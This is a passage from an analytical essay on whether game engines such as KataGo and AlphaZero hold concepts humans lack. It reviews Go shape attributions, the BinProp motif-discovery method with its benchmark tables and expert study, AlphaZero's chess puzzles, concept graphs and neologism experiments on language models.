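Zhou and colleagues call this an AND interaction, because the effect occurs only when every stone in the set is present. They also use OR interactions, whose effect occurs when at least one stone is present. Suppose either of two stones alone raises the score from 0 to 1, and adding the other changes nothing. Describing this takes three AND interactions (1, 1 and −1) but only one OR interaction (1). They divide the score between the two kinds to make the total size of the effects as small as possible.

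Ten stones give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boards to evaluate, and 40 stones would give more than a trillion. The researchers therefore analyse only ten stones per position, five of each colour, and treat the others as fixed background. The method can't find an idea that depends on the arrangement of more than ten stones, which probably excludes many whole-board strategies.

In KataGo's positions, 80–85% of the interactions had negligible effects, but most of the important ones involved many stones. Zhou and colleagues traced this pattern to the unusual boards created by removing stones. KataGo trained mostly on positions with similar numbers of black and white stones, and its score levels off when one colour has far more. After they corrected for this levelling off, the interactions among many stones weakened, and more than 90% of all effects across 50 positions were small. A single position still needed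 about 100 to 250 interactions.

The smaller interactions are more useful as candidate ideas because they carry over better to other positions. In one example, three-stone shapes from one position also worked in another, while an eight-stone shape did not.

The full set of effects always adds up to the network's score, whatever the network has learned, so an accurate reconstruction is evidence of shapes only if a few effects are enough. But the fitting procedure favours a few large effects, and it lets each board's score shift by up to 0.38 to absorb noise.

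### Which shapes surprised professional players?

To make these interactions simple enough for a player to study, Zhou and colleagues looked for coalitions, which are groups of stones that appear together in many interactions. A coalition's attribution is the sum of its shares of every interaction that contains it. For instance, a three-stone coalition gets three quarters of the effect of a four-stone interaction. Guided by professional players, the researchers chose 50 coalitions and compared each one's attribution with what the players would expect.

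In one game, a three-stone shape had a higher attribution for White than the same shape with a fourth stone added. The players agreed, because they considered the fourth stone a wasted move once the other three were in place.

Other results from the same game confused them. One group of three stones had an attribution of +1.00, which favours White, and another had −1.15, which favours Black, although the groups shared two stones. On this scale, +1.00 would raise White's chances in an even game from 50% to about 73%. In a different game, adding a black stone raised the attribution for White. The researchers took this to mean that the network rated the move as low-value, but the players thought it was valuable.

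But comparing groups of different sizes is misleading, as the two-stone example shows. Stone B alone gets an attribution of 0.9 (0.5 plus half of the pair's 0.8), while A and B together get 0.8. The researchers would read this drop as a sign that A is a poor move, yet removing A lowers White's score from 1.5 to 0.3. The players' agreement about the wasted move and their disagreement about the black stone could both come from the measure rather than from KataGo's judgement. The conflicting three-stone groups do not have this problem, because they are the same size.

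KataGo may also be wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that get KataGo to pass too early and lose. KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on, which counts against some people's suggestion that it passed because its settings imitate human habits. Errors seem even more likely on boards with stones missing, since KataGo has rarely trained on such positions.

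The professionals who judged the shapes also co-wrote the study, so they were not independent. Zhou and colleagues report that many shapes fitted human understanding and a few conflicted with it, but they give no counts.

In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) hired five expert players for a study of KataGo. They took some shapes from classical human play and others from the network's strongest interactions, and excluded any with more than six stones because these often had little effect. Some of the network's shapes did not fit the players' intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people judge a shape by looking a few moves ahead, while the value network reflects regularities from many more games.

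The experts said they had learned something new from the shapes, which is weaker evidence than the grandmasters' puzzle scores in chess.

Zheng and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a network treats a group as a unit. They measure the share of the group's effects that comes from interactions containing all of its members. On artificial functions with known groups, this share averaged 0.948 for real groups and 0.013 for false ones. Researchers could use the measure to discard doubtful Go shapes before asking experts about them.

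### BinProp: ideas written as programs

BinProp, the method in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, uses a language model to propose ideas, called motifs, without examining the game engine's internals. The language model writes each motif as a short Python function that takes a position and returns true or false. BinProp then runs the function on 200,000 chess positions. In half of them, the side to move is ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns according to Stockfish, and in the other half it is behind by the same margin.

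BinProp keeps an idea only if it is true more often in winning positions than in losing ones, by more than one percentage point. "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, a gap of 56 points. To avoid near-duplicates, BinProp rejects an idea if more than 70% of the winning positions where it is true also fit one already kept, unless the new idea has the larger gap and can replace the old one. The language model receives the result of each attempt and generates another idea, for 100 rounds.

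To explain a move, BinProp compares positions that Stockfish reaches after that move with those it reaches after a weaker one. It selects ideas that are true in the first set and false in the second, favouring those with a large gap overall.

The researchers test the selected ideas on 24 further positions in three groups of eight:

- positions after the best move, where the advantage remains
- positions after the weaker move
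- "nearby negatives", which follow the best move for a while until a later mistake loses the advantage

The idea should be true in the first group and false in the other two. Its generalisation score is the lowest of its success rates in the three groups. If an idea is true in seven of the eight good positions, false in all eight after the weaker move and false in two of the eight nearby negatives, it scores 2 ÷ 8 = 25%. The nearby negatives help rule out coincidences. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true in a nearby negative, so it did not explain the advantage.

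### Results in four games

The researchers repeated the procedure for Go, draughts and shogi, with a suitable engine for each. They used eight language models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The table gives the average percentage score over 100 positions per game, first for ideas the model wrote directly for the position and then for BinProp.

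| Model | Chess | Go | Draughts | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1 → 29.6 | 15.9 → 31.4 | 35.5 → 24.1 | 26.9 → 32.7 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 → 29.1 | 19.0 → 30.1 | 42.5 → 48.3 | 30.0 → 32.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 → 25.4 | 18.1 → 30.3 | 37.1 → 49.7 | 29.7 → 31.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 → 23.3 | 14.1 → 29.9 | 35.9 → 50.6 | 23.1 → 33.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9 → 21.6 | 14.1 → 27.4 | 41.5 → 52.8 | 25.3 → 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 → 21.4 | 5.1 → 14.9 | 13.0 → 35.2 | 8.6 → 29.3 |
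| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 → 20.5 | 24.5 → 30.0 | 39.3 → 50.2 | 27.5 → 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 10.9 → 26.4 | 37.8 → 40.1 | 20.4 → 23.3 |

BinProp improved the score in 31 of the 32 cases. The exception was Fable 5, which scored worse in draughts. In chess, the average gain was 15.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 13.5 to 17.9.

The researchers also tried a method that writes commentary from probes for 21 named concepts in Leela Chess Zero. With Fable 5, it scored 5.1%, compared with 29.6% for BinProp.

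The scores are still low. A function that returned true or false at random for each position would average about 35%, more than any model achieved in chess, Go or shogi. This calculation is not in the paper, and the comparison is a little unfair to BinProp because a real idea tends to give the same answer on eight similar boards. A single mistaken feature can therefore reduce its score to 0, while random answers spread their errors evenly. Even so, most of BinProp's ideas do not reliably explain why the better move keeps the advantage.

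The score does measure something about chess. The researchers used sets of ten ideas to choose between pairs of continuations, and sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

### What did chess players think of the explanations?

Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with ones that the same language models wrote directly. Nine were FIDE Masters, three were International Masters and the other three held lower titles. Each question showed two positions and two explanations of why one position was stronger, and the players chose the better explanation. They did not know which method had produced which explanation.

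The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval of 48.5% to 70.9%. The interval includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6%, but this figure is based on 71 choices and has an interval of 48.4% to 94.7%.

The test measured which explanation was better, not whether the idea was new. None of the players was a grandmaster, so even if an idea had surprised them, stronger players might have known it.

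### Strange shapes and useful programs

The Go professionals' confusion in Zhou and colleagues' study is some evidence that people lack an idea, but the study doesn't show that KataGo's judgement is right. BinProp, by contrast, tests whether an idea works in other positions, but not whether people already had it.

Most of BinProp's ideas are familiar. Material advantage and the bishop pair appear in the sets of ideas for most models. In Go, one idea counts each side's stones in groups with only one or two adjacent empty points, and any Go player knows that such groups are in danger.

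A few ideas are odder. In chess, one from GLM-5.2 counts only the material in the block of squares from c3 to f6 and requires a lead of two points there. One from Opus 5 compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the piece that moves, and requires the opponent's share to be at least 12 percentage points higher. Players probably don't calculate either quantity, but the first resembles control of the centre and the second resembles having few safe moves. The researchers measure how unique an idea is only by comparing it with the ideas of other language models.

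BinProp is also limited to ideas that a language model can generate and write as programs in terms of pieces, squares and legal moves. A new combination of familiar terms could pass its tests, but an idea that people have no terms for would pass only if a program happened to match it. Even for AlphaGo's move 37, three of the ideas BinProp had already found were true after the move but not after KataGo's alternatives. These ideas may correctly explain the move, but BinProp can't examine how AlphaGo chose it.

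Researchers could combine the two methods by writing KataGo's strange shapes as programs, testing whether they separate good positions from bad ones, and showing the successful shapes to professionals who took no part in the study. If those players still found a shape strange, it would be a much better candidate for a new idea than anything either method has produced so far.

### Spectral tests outside chess

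No published study seems to have repeated Schut and colleagues' spectral test on a network that plays Go, shogi or draughts. Two Go studies compare human and computer games using eigenvalues, which summarise a square matrix much as singular values do for any matrix. Neither examines a network's activations.

Coquidé, Georgeot and Giraud (2017), in *Distinguishing humans from computers in the game of go*, looked at the 3×3 area around each move, which has 1,107 possible arrangements when rotations, reflections and colour swaps are treated as the same. They linked two arrangements whenever a move in one led to a nearby move in the other. They then built three matrices of these links, one from 8,000 amateur games, one from 8,000 games by the program GNU Go, and one from 8,000 games by the program Fuego.

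They ranked the arrangements by importance using PageRank, a method best known for ranking web pages. Rankings typically differed by 44 places between two separate samples of 4,000 human games, by 24 between two samples of GNU Go's games, and by 193 between human and GNU Go games. The chess rank test had no comparisons within each source, so the difference in Go is much more convincing.

The eigenvalues of the three matrices also differed, and GNU Go's were furthest from the human ones. But GNU Go is a relatively weak program, so a clear difference in eigenvalues can come from an unusual way of playing rather than from knowledge that strong players lack.

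*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly different parts of a board depend on one another. KataGo first predicts who will end up controlling each point. The researchers then add a stone at random, see which groups and contested areas change together, and repeat this many times. The results fill a matrix of dependencies, and its largest eigenvalue is the position's "tension". The tension is 1 for two groups that depend only on each other with strength 1, and 2 for three groups that all depend on one another with strength 1.

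Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, then rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019, after AlphaGo's victory. Recent professionals are closer in tension than earlier ones to Leela Zero, a neural-network Go engine, which suggests they may have learned from machines to leave more of the board unsettled. AlphaGo cannot have caused the whole change, because the rise started before 2016.

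For most of the game, however, a program that played random legal moves produced the highest tension. Tension also fell as human players became stronger. Both results are a reason to include random and weak players as controls in a spectral test on Go. Researchers could run this test with KataGo and professional games from before AlphaGo's 2016 victory.

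## Is a machine concept a new idea or a new use of old ones?

Schut and colleagues published several puzzles for one of AlphaZero's concepts, with AlphaZero's lines, and a grandmaster's comments on two of the puzzles. That is enough to go through the moves one by one and ask which ideas the grandmaster already had.

Chess notation names each square by a letter (a to h, from White's left) and a number (1 to 8, from White's side). A capital letter before the square names the piece, with N for knight because K is the king, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An x means a capture, and three dots mark a move by Black. So 9.Bg5 means that White's ninth move was bishop to g5.

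### 9.Bg5 and the pawn on h6

The position after 9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3 is the same as after the grandmaster's 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

That difference decides one line in which White gives up the queen. In the table, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, and a queen 9.

| Move | What happens | White's balance |
|---|---|---|
| 10...O-O | Black's king castles to safety | 0 |
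| 11.Nxd4 | White's knight takes a knight | +3 |
| 11...exd4 | A pawn takes White's knight | 0 |
| 12.Qxd4 | White's queen takes that pawn | +1 |
| 12...Ng4 | Black's other knight steps aside, so the bishop behind it attacks the queen | +1 |
| 13.hxg4 | White leaves the queen and takes the knight | +4 |
| 13...Bxd4 | Black's bishop takes the queen | −5 |
| 14.Bxd4 | White's bishop takes the bishop | −2 |

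White is two points behind in material with no immediate win, and goes on bringing out pieces. Even so, White is better as long as Black's pawn is on h6, probably because of White's rook in the corner, which gains the h-file when White's h-pawn captures on g4. Black's king would guard a pawn on h7, but the only guard of a pawn on h6 was the bishop that Black has just exchanged.

The lines printed beside the puzzle do not include the sacrifice. In them, Black exchanges knights first and White stands slightly better after 17.g4. In the published comment, the grandmaster discusses these lines and does not mention the queen. The grandmaster explains 9.Bg5 in ordinary terms, saying that with the pawn on h6, Black's advance f5 "is not great", and that the pawn "serves as a hook", meaning White's g-pawn can attack it and open lines towards the king. The grandmaster may therefore never have considered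 the sacrifice, which is the part Schut and colleagues call potentially novel.

### 21.Qd2 and the pawn on b4

In the other puzzle, White's king is on b1 and AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move 21.Qd2, which stops Black's knight from jumping to e4 and protects White's pawn on f4. The grandmaster chose the more active 21.g5, which chases the knight, and planned to line up both rooks on the h-file. Both rooks also go there in AlphaZero's main line, so the two plans overlap.

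AlphaZero's other idea is a pawn advance on the opposite wing, in front of White's own king. In one side line, Black moves both rooks to the h-file, and White pushes a pawn to b4 on move 26. Black's queen takes the pawn with check. White's king moves into the corner, and White gives up another pawn and then a knight. Moving the knight clears the third row, so a rook can cross from h3 to a3 and attack on the queenside while Black's rooks are still on the kingside. Schut and colleagues judge White to be better at the end, although White has given up a knight and three pawns.

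After seeing the line, the grandmaster called 21.Qd2 "a useful move" and the b4 advance "not natural". In the journal article, Schut and colleagues apply both phrases to a single idea, but the grandmaster was describing two moves and found only the second strange.

| Element | Did players already know it? | The grandmaster's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Provoking h6 with the bishop | Yes, it is a standard technique | "clever" |
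| Using the pawn on h6 as a target | Yes | Explained it in familiar terms |
| Giving up the queen for a long-term advantage | Yes, but it is rare | None published |
| Stopping a knight jump with 21.Qd2 | Yes | "a useful move" |
| Advancing a pawn in front of one's own king | Yes, but it breaks a basic rule | "not natural" |

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. That description would fit much good chess, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

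After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster solved two new puzzles. The solution to one was 24.Bb3, which ties a black rook to the defence of a pawn before White acts on the other wing. The solution to the other was 22...Bc6, which discourages White from advancing the f-pawn. Both are quiet, restraining moves like 21.Qd2. The published lines contain no queen sacrifice and no pawn advance in front of the player's own king, so solving these puzzles is evidence that the grandmaster learned the more familiar part of the concept.

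### A graph of related concepts

To describe their concepts better, Schut and colleagues linked them to named concepts, such as Stockfish's scores and the themes of the Strategic Test Suite. They reasoned that related concepts should occur in the same positions. For a concept visible on a single board, they measured its presence as the product **v** · **z** of the concept vector and the activations. For a concept that unfolds over several moves, they added up the scores along AlphaZero's chosen line.

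They then predict each concept's score *s* from the scores of all the others:

*s* = β₁*s*₁ + β₂*s*₂ + …

A penalty on the squared weights β keeps them small. If a weight differs from zero at the 5% significance level, the researchers draw an arrow from the predicting concept to the predicted one. They measured the scores on 2,000 positions from human games and 2,000 from AlphaZero's games.

Removing near-duplicates left 791 concepts, with 180,609 of 625,681 possible arrows, or 29%. On average, about 228 arrows point to each concept. Even if no two concepts were related, a 5% test would produce about 31,000 arrows by chance. If the two directions are independent, two concepts picked at random have about an even chance of being linked in at least one direction. A link between a new concept and a familiar one is therefore almost no evidence about what the new concept is.

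The size of a weight is more informative. For the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2, the two named concepts with the largest weights are space (the area a side controls) and recapture. The weight from the new concept to White's space is positive, which fits plans that gain space. The weight from White's space to the new concept is negative, and Schut and colleagues suggest this is because a side is more likely to plan to gain space when it has little.

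But the opposite signs may be an artifact of the fitting method. When two concepts are each regressed on the other in an ordinary regression, both weights equal the covariance (a measure of how the two scores vary together) divided by a variance. Variances are positive, so the weights must have the same sign. This remains true when the regressions include other concepts, if both use the same data and no penalty. Opposite signs must therefore come from the penalty, different data or different versions of the space score.

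The graph for another concept is also hard to interpret. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as playing with more space but less material, which would suggest a large weight on space, but its two largest weights involve active rooks and king safety.

To check the arrows in their concept graph, the researchers trained a weak copy of AlphaZero on one concept's puzzles, then tested it on linked and unlinked concepts. Because some concepts are easier than others, they subtracted the scores of a copy trained on random positions. For example, if the concept-trained copy scored 50% on linked concepts and 35% on unlinked ones, and the randomly trained copy scored 30% and 25%, the gains would be 20 and 10 points, which would support the graph. The actual gains were significantly larger for linked concepts, but the published curves cover only two concepts, each with five linked and five unlinked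 ones.

A link between a discovered concept and a named one is evidence that they share something, but that would be true whether the discovered concept was a new idea or a variation on an old one. It would be more useful to measure how accurately all the named concepts together predict the discovered one. If they explained 95% of the variation in its score, the concept would probably be a mixture of known ideas. If they explained 20%, it would either be a more complicated mixture or contain something unnamed.

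### Is a new priority new knowledge?

Schut and colleagues count new ways of using old ideas as superhuman knowledge. Players learn rules of thumb early on, such as controlling the centre and bringing the king to safety, and these influence which ideas they consider in a position. AlphaZero never learned these rules of thumb, and it seems to give less weight to material and more to space and active pieces. On this view, a player who learns when to ignore king safety and push a pawn to b4 has learned something new, even though every part of the plan is familiar.

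*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) distinguishes implicit concepts, which change which of the available moves a player examines first, from explicit concepts, which add a kind of step that was not available before. Its example of an explicit concept comes from the puzzle of whether someone could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Trying more routes could not settle the question, so Euler counted the bridges at each piece of land. A walker who enters a place must also leave it, so every place except the start and finish needs an even number of bridges, but all four places in Königsberg had an odd number.

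Asvin G. argues that mathematics sometimes needs explicit concepts, whereas implicit ones are enough for chess and Go. If so, it would be unfair to dismiss AlphaZero's ideas as mere changes of priority, because even a familiar concept like the fork only helps a player choose which legal moves to look at first.

The b4 advance fits the view that a machine concept is a new use of old ones well. The grandmaster knew about pawn advances and king safety, and AlphaZero ranked them differently. But to count as a concept, a new priority needs to apply to more than one position. Asvin G. considers an idea that solves a single problem closer to a trick than a concept, and b4 is the only published example from this concept in which a pawn advance exposes the player's own king.

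A combination of known ideas can also be new if it predicts something that its parts do not. Asvin G.'s example is Dmitri Mendeleev, who combined atomic weights with shared chemical properties in the periodic table and used the gaps to predict undiscovered elements. For 9.Bg5, the equivalent prediction would be that a pawn on h6 makes similar queen sacrifices work in other positions. Researchers could check this with an engine, but Schut and colleagues report no such test.

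### Known ideas and deeper calculation

Others would say that AlphaZero has the same ideas as people and looks further ahead, which is roughly the view in the Lichess post on 9.Bg5. Schut and colleagues write that in the b4 line, "the more general rules here are discarded based on concrete analysis". This partly supports that view, because a calculation that justifies breaking a rule in one position does not give a player a better rule.

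But calculation does not fully explain either puzzle. The queen sacrifice leaves White two points behind in material with no forced win. A player who calculated every move up to 14.Bxd4 would still have to judge that White is better, which depends on knowing how much an exposed king and an open file are worth. Researchers could show grandmasters the position after 14.Bxd4 and ask who stands better. If they answered correctly, the original puzzle was probably hard because it required seeing that far ahead. If they didn't, AlphaZero would have a judgement that they lack.

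The reasons for 21.Qd2, by contrast, are quick to see. The queen stops a knight jump and protects a pawn. The grandmaster understood both but had still preferred to attack. This looks like a difference in priorities, although the full case for 21.Qd2 also depends on what happens many moves later.

The teaching experiment on weaker copies of AlphaZero is another reason to doubt that calculation fully explains the concepts. After being taught, the copies chose better moves in unseen puzzles without any search. A network can look ahead internally, but a calculation that applied to only one position would not have helped with others.

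### Do new concepts need new words?

Been Kim, a co-author of the AlphaZero study, has argued that people may need new language to understand machines. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) develop this argument in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. Researchers who call something in a network "sentiment" may assume that it works like human sentiment, and a new word would remind them to check whether it does.

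They also consider the objection that existing words are enough because people can always describe a new idea at greater length. They agree that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that long descriptions are awkward to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time and could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are useful. But it allows that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, so the need for a new word is not evidence that the concept itself is new.

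The grandmaster easily discussed both puzzles in existing chess language, but the idea that supposedly connects them has no name. A new word might eventually help players recognise it, as "fork" and "pin" do, though somebody would first have to work out when the word applies. The connection could also be hard to describe because the concept vector mixes several unrelated ideas.

Experiments with new words have so far used language models, not chess engines. Hewitt and colleagues add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. In one experiment, they had Google's Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a new word to stand for the quality of answers it scored highly. Asking for an answer that was "extremely" good by this measure produced an average score of 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for "extremely not" good. An example of a good answer used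 rich, enthusiastic language, while the lowest scores often went to refusals. People can understand both preferences without a new word.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers and flattery. On average, each word reproduced 92% of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. They then asked Gemma what the new words meant, had another model summarise its replies, and put the summaries into prompts in place of the words. These descriptions reproduced 83% of the difference, while the best single synonym reproduced only 39%. For most of these concepts, a long enough description in ordinary language worked nearly as well as a new word.

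Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that a model gives as synonyms but that make no sense to people. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median reply from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The models are using an unusual word for brevity, an idea people already understand. AlphaZero may similarly be using a familiar idea in an unusual way.

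A better example of a machine concept is the quality of being an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. People have no everyday word for this quality. A small language model produced such answers 67% of the time with a new word trained to convey the quality, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples. This suggests that a new word can sometimes convey what a few examples cannot, at least to a small language model. Grandmasters also saw only four examples of each AlphaZero concept.

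Chess researchers could adapt the test of replacing a word with its description. One group of strong players would study puzzles that illustrate a concept, another would read a description of it, and both would then try new puzzles. If the description helped as much as studying the puzzles, existing words would be enough to convey that concept.

### Discovering concepts and describing them

Sparse autoencoders can also find concepts that researchers did not think of in advance. Peng and colleagues contrast this use with tasks that start from a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions it. Simpler methods have often done better on those tasks.

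In one application, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on headlines. They trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines and selected the features that best predicted clicks. A language model then read examples with high and low values of each feature and described how they differed. These descriptions predicted clicks better than those from methods without an autoencoder.

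Because the result is a description, researchers can label texts for the concept without the network and check whether it still predicts clicks, so an unreliable feature does little harm. Schut and colleagues cannot check the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 this way, because nobody has described it precisely enough for a player to label new positions.

Peng and colleagues define a concept by a natural-language description, and researchers judge the description by how well labels based on it match the feature. A feature that needed a new word would probably do badly on this check, and so would one that was only noise.
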